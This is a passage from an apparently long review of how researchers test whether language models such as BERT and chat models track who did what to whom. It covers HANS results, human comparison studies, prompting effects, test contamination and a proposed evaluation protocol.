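Psychologists have found some errors of this kind. The children in Bever's experiments sometimes reversed the roles in passives, and "garden-path" sentences can mislead adults because their beginnings suggest a reading that later proves wrong. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most readers first think the man hunted the deer, but "ran" then shows that "the deer" is the subject of a new clause.

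Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) asked whether readers fully correct this mistake in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*. In one experiment, 36 students read such sentences at their own pace and answered a question after each, such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" They wrongly said yes 28.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for control sentences like "While the man hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods". When the misleading phrase was longer ("the deer that was brown and graceful"), the error rate rose to 43.7%, compared with 16.3% for the matching controls. The students were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

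World knowledge had a large effect on the error rate. When the deer "paced in the zoo" instead of running into the woods, errors on the short sentences fell to 11.1%, about the same as for the controls. HANS has a similar pattern, in which "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager" does not imply "The actors presented the professors". Across the 100 BERT runs, accuracy on this pattern ranged from 2% to 13%. People answered a comparable question correctly about 71% of the time, though the task was different.

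Adults also make errors on passives. In Ferreira's 2003 listening experiments, people heard a sentence and then named either the agent (who did the action) or the patient (who was acted on). Cutter, Paterson and Filik, in *Online representations of non-canonical sentences are more than good-enough*, give average accuracies of about 96% for sentences with the agent first, 86% for plausible sentences with the patient first, and 72% for implausible sentences with the patient first, such as "The dog was bitten by the man". People who answered wrongly usually took the dog to be the biter. Ferreira's explanation was that people use two quick rules, which can override a full analysis of the grammar. They take the first noun as the agent, and they prefer the more likely event.

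Later work suggests that some of these errors arise when people answer the question rather than when they read the sentence. According to Cutter and colleagues, Gibson and colleagues found in 2013 that ordinary comprehension questions produced only about 2 to 4 percentage points more errors on passives than on actives. When Bader and Meng (2018) asked people to judge quickly whether a sentence was plausible, participants were highly accurate even on implausible passives. Bader and Meng argue that people understand the sentence correctly but sometimes retrieve the wrong noun when asked which one had a given role.

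Cutter and colleagues tested this without asking about roles. They had 120 people read sentences like "It was the king that was executed by the peasant", followed by a sentence in which either the peasant or the king rode home. A reader who had reversed the roles should have slowed down when the peasant rode home and not when the king did. The reading times showed no evidence that people reversed the roles more often in passives than in actives.

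Paolazzi, Grillo and colleagues (2019), in *Passives are not hard to interpret but hard to remember*, found that people read passives faster than actives in all four experiments, but made more errors on passives when answering questions about who did what to whom. In the fourth experiment, the difference in accuracy between actives and passives was related to people's working memory.

The wording of the question therefore matters when comparing people with models. People asked about roles and a model tested on NLI pairs could score differently even if they understood the sentences equally well. But even the lowest human score here, 72%, is far above the best BERT run's 4% on reversed passives.

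### Whether the comparison is fair

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that a system may fail because it lacks the relevant knowledge (competence) or because something else stops it from showing that knowledge (performance). For example, babies stare longer at an object that appears to float, which suggests that they know objects fall. When they drop a toy, it is probably because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know it will fall.

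Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, and adapting the task to each when identical conditions would be misleading. In one study, image classifiers that had to choose from a fixed list of labels confidently labeled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict, even though the classifiers' answers had seemed unlike anything a person would give.

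Some differences remain after such adjustments. Nine image networks stayed at or near chance when they had to learn to judge whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Firestone argues that neither human limits nor the choice of labels could explain this result.

Lampinen raised a related objection about language models in 2024. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes it, people may get instructions, practice and attention checks, while models get the test with no examples. The students in Christianson and colleagues' study had written instructions and ten practice sentences. A chat model given only the question could do worse because it lacks similar help. The objection is weaker for BERT on HANS, since fine-tuning on MNLI had given it many labeled examples of the task, though few like those in HANS.

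*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always shows a missing ability. A model might be able to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, for example, but do badly when asked to state a judgment about them. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites Hu and Frank's finding that such extra demands hid what models can do.

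Researchers can also be unfair to a model by expecting too much of it. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that it may be inconsistent to excuse people's mistakes as slips while treating a model's mistakes as a lack of competence. Demanding near-perfect scores from a model on HANS would be unfair in this way, because careful crowdworkers scored 76%. The linguists' score of 97% is better evidence that the labels are right than of how people ordinarily read.

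Comparing BERT with people makes it less likely that general difficulty or confusion about the task explains BERT's errors. Either should cause errors on both labels, as apparently happened with the crowdworkers, but almost all of BERT's errors were on one label. The comparison can't show whether BERT lacks the relevant knowledge or has it but doesn't use it.

### Checking the other explanations

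Before attributing a low score to a shortcut, a researcher should consider what else could have caused it. The main alternatives call for different checks:

| Other explanation | Check | Evidence for BERT on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| The label is disputable | Avoid verbs like "met", and have several people label the items independently | Linguists agreed with 97% of the labels |
| The words or constructions are unfamiliar | Use verbs common in the training data, and include entailed items with the same construction | BERT got 100% of the entailed passives right |
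| The hypothesis describes an unlikely event | Use reversible sentences | The nouns can plausibly fill either role |
| The model favors one answer on every kind of item | Test it on items without full overlap | BERT scored 84% on MNLI |
| The training run was unlucky | Train the model several times | Swaps varied from 0% to 66%, passives only from 0% to 4% |
| The model misunderstood the instructions | Add easy control items, and vary the wording | BERT received no written instructions |

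Argument swaps are especially prone to disputed labels. With verbs like "met", "married" and "resembled", the swapped sentence is still true, so a template that marks every swap as *non-entailment* would count the right answer as an error. A writer can leave these verbs out, as Kim and colleagues did with "meet" and "kiss", but independent labels may reveal others the writer missed. If a model's errors are mostly on items that people also dispute, they are more likely due to the labels than to a shortcut.

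Some MNLI labels are doubtful. All 100 BERT runs disagreed with the official label on 526 of the 9,815 development examples. In one of these, the premise is that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds are empty, and the hypothesis adds "said the report". The official label is *entailment*, although the premise mentions no report. McCoy, Min and Linzen consider this label arguably wrong, so the models' answer may have been right.

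The same 526 examples also provide some evidence that the problem extends beyond artificial sentences. In one premise, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle. The hypothesis swaps the two names, so he borrows Whitebelly. All 100 runs got this example wrong too. The example comes from MNLI's ordinary development set, so neither HANS's templates nor its small vocabulary can explain the error. One example can't establish how often such errors occur in ordinary text, but McCoy, Min and Linzen take it and others like it as further evidence for the overlap rule.

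Misunderstood instructions are a bigger concern for models that receive the task as a written prompt. The controls that McCoy and colleagues gave to people would work for these models too. If a model answers that "The doctor saw the lawyer" does not imply the identical sentence, it has probably misunderstood the question or the answer format, and its errors on argument swaps would reveal little about word order. Passing the controls doesn't rule out a subtler misunderstanding, such as treating "implies" as "makes likely". To check for that, a researcher can define the term in the prompt, ask the question in several ways, and see whether the model still fails on the same constructions.

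## Putting who-did-what tests to chat models

A chat model such as ChatGPT can attempt NLI without fine-tuning. The prompt contains the premise, the hypothesis and a question about how they are related, and the model answers in text. Researchers can reuse the sentence pairs that BERT failed, but a wrong answer has more possible causes than it did with BERT.

BERT had learned the task from MNLI alone, so McCoy and colleagues could count how often the overlap rule was right in its training examples. Chat models learn from an enormous amount of general text and then from examples of instructions with good responses, and companies often publish neither. The instruction examples can include NLI. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes FlanV2, a public collection of instructions that contains NLI examples rewritten as prompts, and OLMo-2, an open model that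 was trained on it. A chat model may therefore have picked up some of the crowdworkers' shortcuts.

The prompt also affects the answer. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before it. With a chain-of-thought prompt, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each of these prompts can change the model's score considerably without changing its parameters.

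### Shortcut Suite

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, compared these kinds of prompt on eight models from 2023. Their test, Shortcut Suite, uses 3,000 pairs from MNLI's development set and 3,000 from each of the three groups in HANS, half of them entailed. The table gives the zero-shot results for six of the models. In the HANS columns, the first figure is accuracy on entailed pairs and the second is accuracy on non-entailed pairs:

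| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% / 100% | 95.8% / 73.5% | 96.7% / 80.0% | 85.6% |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3% / 97.7% | 88.6% / 48.6% | 77.9% / 47.2% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.5% / 83.8% | 58.6% / 58.3% | 67.5% / 40.2% | 56.7% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 66.9% / 40.7% | 61.6% / 53.8% | 77.8% / 34.9% | 57.7% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 99.0% / 42.2% | 99.7% / 6.0% | 95.9% / 0.8% | 54.3% |
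| Mistral-7B | 53.9% / 96.2% | 57.9% / 73.9% | 48.8% / 75.9% | 49.4% |

The non-entailed overlap pairs include the argument swaps and reversed passives on which the first BERT scored 0%. GPT-4 got all of them right. It also accepted nearly all the entailed pairs, so it wasn't just rejecting everything.

GPT-4 did worse on the subsequence pairs. In one, the premise is "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" and the hypothesis is "The senators contacted the artists". A model that took the nearest noun before the verb as the agent would accept this hypothesis. But the group also contains quite different patterns, and a single score for all of them can't show whether GPT-4 was using that rule.

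LLaMA2-Chat-13B behaved much more like BERT, accepting almost every subsequence and constituent pair as entailed. Mistral-7B had the opposite bias. It correctly rejected 96.2% of non-entailed overlap pairs, but also wrongly rejected nearly half of the entailed ones. Yuan and colleagues found that it also answered "neutral" too often on MNLI.

They also tested paraphrase identification, using ordinary Quora question pairs and PAWS, a test built from word swaps. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 73.7% on the Quora pairs to 64.2% on PAWS, and Gemini-Pro's fell from 75.9% to 47.4%. The models labeled more of the PAWS pairs as duplicates, as they would if they treated shared words as shared meaning. GPT-4's perfect score on one set of rearranged sentences did not carry over to this task.

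### Examples in the prompt can make a shortcut worse

When Yuan and colleagues put three random solved examples from MNLI in the prompt, LLaMA2-Chat-70B's accuracy fell from 40.7% to 3.6% on non-entailed overlap pairs and rose from 66.9% to 100% on entailed ones. Its accuracy on MNLI hardly changed (57.7% to 57.8%), so testing on MNLI alone would not have revealed the shift. GPT-4 was much steadier, with 99.3% on the non-entailed overlap pairs.

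It is unclear why the examples affected the LLaMA model so much. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models absorb biases from the examples, but three random MNLI pairs would rarely demonstrate the overlap rule. Full overlap occurs in about 0.6% of MNLI's training pairs, so the chance that at least one of the three has it is about 2%. The examples may instead have made the model return to a heuristic it had learned earlier.

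The choice of examples clearly matters. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, Yuan and colleagues also tried examples from the challenge sets themselves:

| Examples in the prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% / 83.8% | 58.6% / 58.3% | 67.5% / 40.2% |
| From MNLI | 93.3% / 38.7% | 91.3% / 23.3% | 96.7% / 9.3% |
| From the same challenge set | 86.3% / 90.3% | 81.7% / 56.3% | 82.3% / 35.0% |

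Averaged over both labels, accuracy in the last row was higher than with no examples in all three groups, although they describe that row as still worse. Scores did fall on the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs, but by much less than the entailed scores rose.

The improvement may not reflect a better grasp of grammar, though, because an example from the same template can reveal the pattern. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, left examples out of their tests because they wanted to measure what a model had already learned, and because each group of items had a structure that a model could easily copy from a few examples.

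Examples have helped in other studies. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025) gave models one example of each answer for inferences involving metaphors, and the smaller models improved substantially. Three random examples may leave out one label or repeat another, which could explain part of the difference. Researchers who use examples should therefore include each label equally often and try several sets of examples.

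### Written reasoning

Yuan and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompts notably reduce reliance on shortcuts. One of their examples is LLaMA2-Chat-13B, whose accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs rose from 0.8% to 41.7% with these prompts. But its accuracy on the entailed pairs fell about as much, from 95.9% to 53.9%, so its average stayed at about 48%. The model answered "entailment" less often but was no better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair.

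LLaMA2-Chat-70B did improve with reasoning. On lexical overlap, its accuracy rose from 66.9% to 74.4% on entailed pairs and from 40.7% to 69.7% on non-entailed ones, which raised d′, the measure of sensitivity, from about 0.2 to 1.2. When the prompt contained both reasoning and three worked examples, the model scored 78.2% and 66.2%, again a d′ of about 1.2. Reasoning seems to have produced the gain, and it also prevented the drop to 3.6% that examples alone had caused.

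Reasoning raised GPT-4's score on non-entailed constituent pairs from 80.0% to 94.0% but lowered its score on non-entailed subsequence pairs from 73.5% to 61.3%.

The written steps suggest how this can happen. Gemini-Pro was asked whether "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" entails "The professor recommended the bankers". It wrongly answered "entailment", justifying this by writing that the two statements were "syntactically identical", even though the manager is the one who recommended the bankers in the first.

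A correct answer can also come with bad reasoning. In another case, the premise was "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers". The model misread it as saying that the doctors believed the managers had made the introduction, and concluded that the hypothesis, "The managers introduced the bankers", was true. It then answered "neutral", which counts as correct. When Basmov and colleagues checked a sample of ChatGPT's explanations on their own items, 23.6% had a correct answer with a correct explanation and another 23.6% had a correct answer with a wrong one, so half of the correct answers had wrong explanations.

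Automatic checks of the reasoning can also be unreliable. Yuan and colleagues used a separate NLI model to look for contradictions among the steps, and counted a response as inconsistent if that model gave any two steps more than a one-in-three probability of contradicting each other. By this measure, only 11.3% of GPT-4's responses on non-entailed overlap pairs were consistent, although all its answers in an equivalent condition were correct. The measure probably penalizes good explanations, because explaining why a hypothesis doesn't follow usually means stating the hypothesis and then something that conflicts with it.

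### Simple inferences about whether something happened

Some NLI errors have nothing to do with mixing up agent and patient. Basmov and colleagues tested inferences that depend on whether the premise presents an event as a fact. People got 97.55% of a sample of these right. The table shows the share of correct answers for four kinds of item:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | People | GPT-4 (June 2023) | ChatGPT (March 2023) |
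|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A balloon hit a light post" | "Something hit a light post" | entailment | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| "She realized that a balloon hit a light post" | "Something hit a light post" | entailment | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| "I suspect a balloon hit a light post" | "Something hit a light post" | neutral | 100% | 3% | 40% |
| "These persons were allegedly inhabiting the home" | "These persons were inhabiting the home" | neutral | 100% | 38% | 9% |

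GPT-4's perfect scores in the first two rows mean less given the third. It answered "entailment" for 97% of the items with verbs like "suspect" and "hope", much as BERT gave the same answer to both kinds of passive. Such verbs did have some effect on GPT-4, however. Adding one to items that paired premises like "She planted blue and purple pansies" with hypotheses about planting pansies reduced its "entailment" answers from 70% to 44%.

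Basmov and colleagues doubt that the overlap rule explains why a model accepts "These persons were inhabiting the home". ChatGPT answered "entailment" more often after they embedded the premise in a longer sentence, even though this reduced the proportion of shared words. They also tested ChatGPT on part of HANS and found that overlap did not push it much towards "entailment". The zero-shot results for GPT-3.5-Turbo in Shortcut Suite are consistent with this, at least for the lexical overlap group, where the model got more of the non-entailed pairs right than the entailed ones.

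With chain-of-thought prompting, ChatGPT was still biased, but in a different way. It answered "entailment" less often after both "realized" and "suspect", although only "suspect" makes the event uncertain. A word-order test should therefore include a few such items as a separate set. Otherwise, a model that has trouble with "believed" or "if" could seem to have trouble telling agents from patients.

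### Answering from stored knowledge

The doctors and lawyers in HANS are anonymous, so a model can't have learned from its training which of them visited the other, though it might have if the sentences used real names. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna et al., 2023) tested whether models accept a hypothesis because they already treat it as true.

In one of their original pairs, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They replaced the premise's predicate with a random one of a suitable type, giving "George Bush resided in Texas". The hypothesis is still true, but the new premise doesn't entail it. Randomly paired predicates hardly ever entail each other, so the researchers counted every "entailment" answer to the altered pairs as an error. They also asked each model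 whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without giving it a premise.

Errors were about twice as likely when the model had labeled the hypothesis true (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B and 2.2 times for GPT-3.5). These ratios don't show how common the errors were. The prompts included four worked examples with explanations, because the models performed poorly without them, sometimes close to random.

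Stored knowledge can make an argument swap easier or harder for a model. If the premise is "Google bought YouTube" and the hypothesis is "YouTube bought Google", a model can reject the hypothesis using stored knowledge that Google was the buyer, without using the premise. If the two sentences are switched, the same knowledge favors the wrong answer, because the hypothesis is true in the real world but contradicts the premise. A test with only the first kind of item would overestimate the model's grasp of word order. Using both kinds distinguishes a grasp of word order from reliance on stored knowledge, and using invented names avoids the problem.

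McKenna and colleagues found a second bias, based on word frequency. A specific word is usually rarer than a more general one and often entails it, as "sprint" entails "run". Using word counts from Google Books as a stand-in for the models' training text, they found that wrong "entailment" answers were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely when the premise's wording was rarer than the hypothesis's. Argument swaps control for this if both sentences use the same verb.

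### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Grammar can also become a shortcut. A model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" may also answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same sequence of parts of speech. Shaib and colleagues propose that models learn to associate sentence patterns with subject areas, and that this sometimes overrides what the words mean.

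They tested this by fine-tuning OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, with a different sentence pattern for each type of fact. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern but only 40% in a pattern from another type. Replacing key words in the usual pattern with antonyms barely changed accuracy (93%). Using random words instead reduced it to 13%, so the "Quickly sit" example is more extreme than the typical result.

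The evidence for commercial models is weaker. Shaib and colleagues tested GPT-4o on judging the sentiment of short messages, using prompts reworded with synonyms. It scored 69% with patterns they classed as familiar and 36% with the others. But they classed an item's pattern as familiar if the model had answered the item correctly with the original wording, and unfamiliar if not. A model that fails a prompt will tend to fail a light rewording of it too, whatever the reason. They acknowledge that they can't confirm whether GPT-4o trained on the data, and they tested no reasoning models.

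Even so, the fine-tuning experiment shows a risk for anyone writing a who-did-what test. If all the passives are about hospitals and all the actives are about courts, a model could learn or apply a different shortcut for each topic. Every sentence pattern should therefore appear with the same mix of topics.

### Which failures newer models still show

By 2024, the strongest chat models no longer made BERT's original error. GPT-4 scored 100% on non-entailed overlap pairs, and its successors are unlikely to have lost the ability. Smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B from 2024, kept the bias for longer. Yuan and colleagues found that the larger LLaMA3-70B, without reasoning, scored 96.8% on non-entailed overlap pairs, but 39.9% on subsequences and 11.1% on constituents.

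Research from 2025 and 2026 gives some evidence about related skills. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri tested several open models on NLI with metaphors, then replaced the metaphorical sentences with literal paraphrases. Average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 85.9% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 90.1% to 84.5% for Gemma 3 27B, although it should have risen if metaphor was the main difficulty. The researchers conclude that word overlap and sentence length affected the models more than metaphor did. However, another language model wrote the paraphrases, so some may have changed the meaning.

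These scores come from a prompt that the researchers call chain-of-thought, but they limited answers to five tokens (words or pieces of words). The models could not write out their reasoning in that space, so the prompt probably helped because its instructions were fuller.

Reasoning can still help smaller recent models a lot. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests words such as "here" and "you", whose meaning depends on who is speaking and where. Turning reasoning on raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 0.44 to 0.86, and a small increase in reasoning effort raised GPT-5-mini's from 0.31 to 0.68. Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 0.97 at every level in the main experiment, but it had an advantage because it had helped create the test. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), Kang, He and colleagues found that even strong models had difficulty restoring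 scrambled four-character idioms, though reasoning usually helped.

Chat models are also still sensitive to the layout of a question. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the four answer options in MMLU, a general-knowledge test. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer between rotations on 20% of the questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 23%. On easier science questions, the figures were 6% and 8%.

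None of these newer studies tests the leading models of 2026 on the HANS pairs, PAWS or reversible passives. They leave open whether such a model would still accept "The senators contacted the artists" in the earlier example, or ignore "allegedly". They document persistent problems mostly in smaller models, and a result for Claude Haiku 4.5 is a poor guide to what a much stronger model would do.

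### Public tests in the training data

Running HANS on those models would not fully settle the matter, because a model that saw this public test in training could reproduce the labels from memory, a problem called contamination. In a milder form, the model has seen other sentences made from the same templates and has learned which label goes with each template.

Contamination makes high scores harder to interpret than low ones, because memorized labels could explain why a model gets argument swaps right but not why it gets them wrong. GPT-4's scores are some evidence that it did not memorize all of HANS, though it could have memorized part of it. The three groups of HANS appear in the same public dataset, so a model that had memorized every label should not have scored 100% on one group and 73.5% on another.

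For models whose training data are secret, the practical check is to write new items with the same structure and compare the scores. Suppose a model gets 98% of 400 public items right but only 90% of 400 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.98 × 0.02/400 + 0.90 × 0.10/400) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 percentage points. A gap of 8 points is nearly five times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The new items might just be harder, though. To check, the researcher can give both sets to people, or to an older model whose training ended before the public set appeared.

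New vocabulary protects against memorized sentences but not against learned templates, so the test should also include some sentence patterns that HANS doesn't have, such as the clefts described earlier. It should stay offline until testing is finished.

### A protocol for a new test

The following design needs no access to the model's internals and separates the main explanations for a wrong answer. It starts with three sentence patterns, each with one hypothesis that follows and one that doesn't:

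| Pattern | Premise | Follows | Does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | "The pilot thanked the nurse" | "The nurse was thanked by the pilot" | "The nurse thanked the pilot" |
| Passive | "The pilot was thanked by the nurse" | "The nurse thanked the pilot" | "The pilot thanked the nurse" |
| Phrase after the subject | "The pilot near the nurse thanked the doctor" | "The pilot thanked the doctor" | "The nurse thanked the doctor" |

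1. **Write fresh items.** Choose 50 sets of nouns and verbs, and write every sentence with the first two nouns in both orders. With three patterns and two hypotheses each, that gives 50 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 600 items. There is a precedent for varying the vocabulary in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which presents the same underlying ordering problems to GPT-5 and other models in several vocabularies, and scores how stable the answers are as well as how accurate.

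2. **Use at least three wordings of the question.** One could ask whether the second sentence follows from the first, another whether it must be true if the first is true, and a third whether someone could accept the first and deny the second. The third reverses the meaning of "yes", which helps to expose a model that simply prefers that word. Wording can matter a lot. Basmov and colleagues found that LLaMA 2 scored 39% on a sample of SNLI with the prompt they had used for OpenAI's models, and 61% with a different one.

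3. **Give the answer options in both orders.** If a model always picks the first option, it will score 50% on a balanced test and change its answer on every item when the order changes.

4. **Run everything with and without reasoning.** If the model has a setting that turns reasoning off, use it, because an instruction in the prompt may not be enough. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models often keep reasoning when told not to. In one of its settings with open-ended questions, two judge models found explicit reasoning in 61 to 62% of the outputs. The researcher should read a sample of the supposedly direct answers to check.

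Three wordings, two option orders and two reasoning settings make twelve conditions, or 7,200 answers. Each condition has 100 items for each combination of pattern and label. If a model gets 90 of those 100 right, the standard error is about 3 points, which is small enough to detect a strong shortcut. Items that share words are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty will be somewhat larger.

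The results should include accuracy for each pattern and label, and the flip rate, which is the share of items on which the answer changes when only the order of the options changes. Two models can both average 80% accuracy across the two orders but have different flip rates. The first might get the same fifth of the items wrong in both orders, for a flip rate of 0%. The second might answer 60% of the items correctly in both orders and always pick the first option on the rest. It would get each of those remaining items right in only one order, so its accuracy would also average 80%, but its flip rate would be 40%. Only the first model's errors are consistent enough to suggest that it applies a rule about the sentences.

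Accuracy and flip rate don't always improve together. Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini answer in its own words, and a second step then matched the answer to one of the options. The flip rate on MMLU fell by 7.6 points, but accuracy hardly changed. Hanna and Feng also recommend counting answers that the scoring program can't read when measuring a method's performance. Otherwise, if the model tends to give unclear answers to the items that are hardest for it, a rise in such answers can look like a rise in accuracy.

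A report of test results should name the exact model version and the test date. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's accuracy on Basmov and colleagues' "allegedly" items fell from 70% to 38%, while its accuracy on the "something" and "someone" items rose from 84% to 100%. The later version answered "entailment" more often, which was correct for the "something" and "someone" items but not for the "allegedly" items.

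## Whether a failing model lacks word order or does not use it

A model that infers "The lawyer saw the doctor" from "The doctor saw the lawyer" may have no usable representation of who saw whom, or it may have one but not use it because its training never penalized ignoring it. In the first case the model has to learn more grammar, while in the second it only has to learn that the task depends on grammar it already represents.

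A model that lacks information about word order and a model that has it but doesn't use it give the same wrong answer, so a challenge set can't tell them apart. Researchers have tried to distinguish them by changing the training data, scrambling the sentences, comparing copies of the same model, and examining what models compute internally.

### Two hypotheses and what each predicts

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, named the two possibilities and tested them on BERT. The representational inadequacy hypothesis is that BERT didn't learn some of the necessary syntax during pretraining. The missed connection hypothesis is that BERT extracts the syntax of a sentence, but MNLI has too few examples that show how syntax affects the answer.

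The hypotheses predict different results if a researcher adds examples of one construction, such as argument swaps, to MNLI and fine-tunes BERT again. If BERT already has the knowledge, a few examples should be enough to make BERT use it, and BERT should also improve on constructions not in the new examples. If BERT lacks the knowledge, it has to learn each construction from scratch. That would take many more examples, and learning about swaps would do little for its handling of relative clauses. Both hypotheses could be true, each for a different part of grammar.

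### Adding swapped sentences to the training data

In their most successful version, Min and colleagues swapped the subject and object of hypotheses from MNLI. They used the original sentence as the premise and the swapped one as the hypothesis, and labelled the pair *non-entailment*. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not imply "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". A program found suitable sentences using the parse trees supplied with MNLI. It didn't check whether the result made sense, so "The carriage made a lot of noise" became "A lot of noise made the carriage".

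They made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 such pairs, the largest about 0.3% the size of MNLI's training set. They added each set to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT 15 times, then compared the averages with those of the 100 ordinary BERT runs from the earlier study of chance variation. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%, while accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS rose from 28% to 46%, 71% and 73% as the sets got larger.

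The table gives the average accuracy for each construction in the lexical overlap group. The third column is based on the example that Min and colleagues give for each one, and records whether the hypothesis keeps the premise's words in their original order:

| Construction | Correct answer | Original order kept? | No swaps added | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument swap | non-entailment | no | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
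| Prepositional phrase | non-entailment | no | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clause | non-entailment | no | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Conjunction | non-entailment | no | 45% | 59% | 69% | 81% |
| Passive | non-entailment | yes | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Passive | entailment | no | 100% | 99% | 67% | 67% |
| Event inside a relative clause | entailment | no | 98% | 94% | 74% | 76% |
| Conjunction | entailment | yes | 83% | 78% | 68% | 66% |
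| Relative clause | entailment | yes | 99% | 98% | 89% | 89% |
| Prepositional phrase | entailment | yes | 100% | 98% | 85% | 86% |

The perfect score on argument swaps is the least surprising result, because BERT had trained on that pattern, though with different words. The gains on prepositional phrases, relative clauses and conjunctions are more informative, since the added examples were not designed to teach any of these. Min and colleagues take these gains as support for the missed connection hypothesis. Adding pairs with scrambled words and random labels didn't help, so the benefit depended on how the sentences were changed.

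The reversed passives support the other hypothesis. BERT's accuracy on them reached 29% with 405 swaps but was only 13% with 1,215. Min and colleagues suggest that pretraining may not have given BERT a strong representation of the passive, and that BERT might need far more examples to learn what passives mean for NLI. With 1,215 added examples built from passives, accuracy was only 1%. But those examples had the passive in the hypothesis, while HANS has it in the premise, so they may have been a poor match for the test.

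The gains were also smaller outside the lexical overlap group. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 5% to 23% in the subsequence group and from 13% to 18% in the constituent group. The only large improvement in either group was on pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", where accuracy rose from 2% to 50%.

### A simpler rule that fits most of the gains

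Accuracy on the entailed lexical overlap pairs fell from 96% to 77%, so part of the gain on the non-entailed pairs came from answering "entailment" less often. The average over both labels rose from 62% to 75%, but the sensitivity measure d′, calculated from the same averages, rose only from about 1.2 to 1.4. Without the passives, d′ rises from about 1.2 to 2.0.

The passives lower the overall figure because BERT came to accept wrong hypotheses about them more often than right ones. After training with 1,215 swaps, it accepted 67% of the hypotheses that followed from a passive and 87% of those that reversed the roles. A model that knew nothing about passives should have accepted both kinds equally often.

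One rule that would produce this pattern is to reject any hypothesis that puts the premise's words in a different order. The added swaps would teach this rule, because they all reorder the words and are labeled *non-entailment*. Given the premise "The senators were helped by the managers", a model following this rule would wrongly accept "The senators helped the managers", which keeps the senators, the helping and the managers in the same order. It would wrongly reject "The managers helped the senators", which reverses that order.

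The rule fits most of the other results too. It gives the right answer for the four non-entailed constructions on which BERT improved most. Among the entailed constructions, accuracy fell by 33 and 22 points where the hypothesis reorders the words, and by 10 to 17 points where it doesn't. Hypotheses in the subsequence and constituent groups always keep the original order, so the rule also predicts little improvement there.

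This rule can't be the whole explanation, because it would reject all the true passives, and BERT still accepted two thirds of them. It also doesn't explain the improvement on the "heard" sentences. But it does weaken Min and colleagues' conclusion that the swaps made BERT use abstract syntax, because BERT may mostly have learned to detect changes in word order without learning how they affect meaning.

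Even so, the missed connection hypothesis would be partly right. BERT must represent word order to apply the rule, and a few hundred examples were enough to make it use that information. The experiment gives weaker evidence that BERT also represented which noun was the agent and which was the patient but did not use this.

### Scrambling the words

If ordinary training data seldom require word order, a model should do well on ordinary tasks even with scrambled sentences. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested this on six tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller relative, ALBERT. For each model, they kept only examples it had classified correctly, with equal numbers of each label. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. In a separate test, they swapped only two randomly chosen nouns.

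Accuracy on the original examples was 100% by design, and guessing would give 50%. The table shows the average for the three models after each change:

| Task | What the model decides | Words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 51% | 72% |
| RTE | whether a text implies a sentence | 76% | 86% |
| QQP | whether two Quora questions are duplicates | 83% | 87% |
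| MRPC | whether two sentences are paraphrases | 84% | 97% |
| SST-2 | whether a film review is positive | 84% | 98% |
| QNLI | whether a passage answers a question | 89% | 94% |

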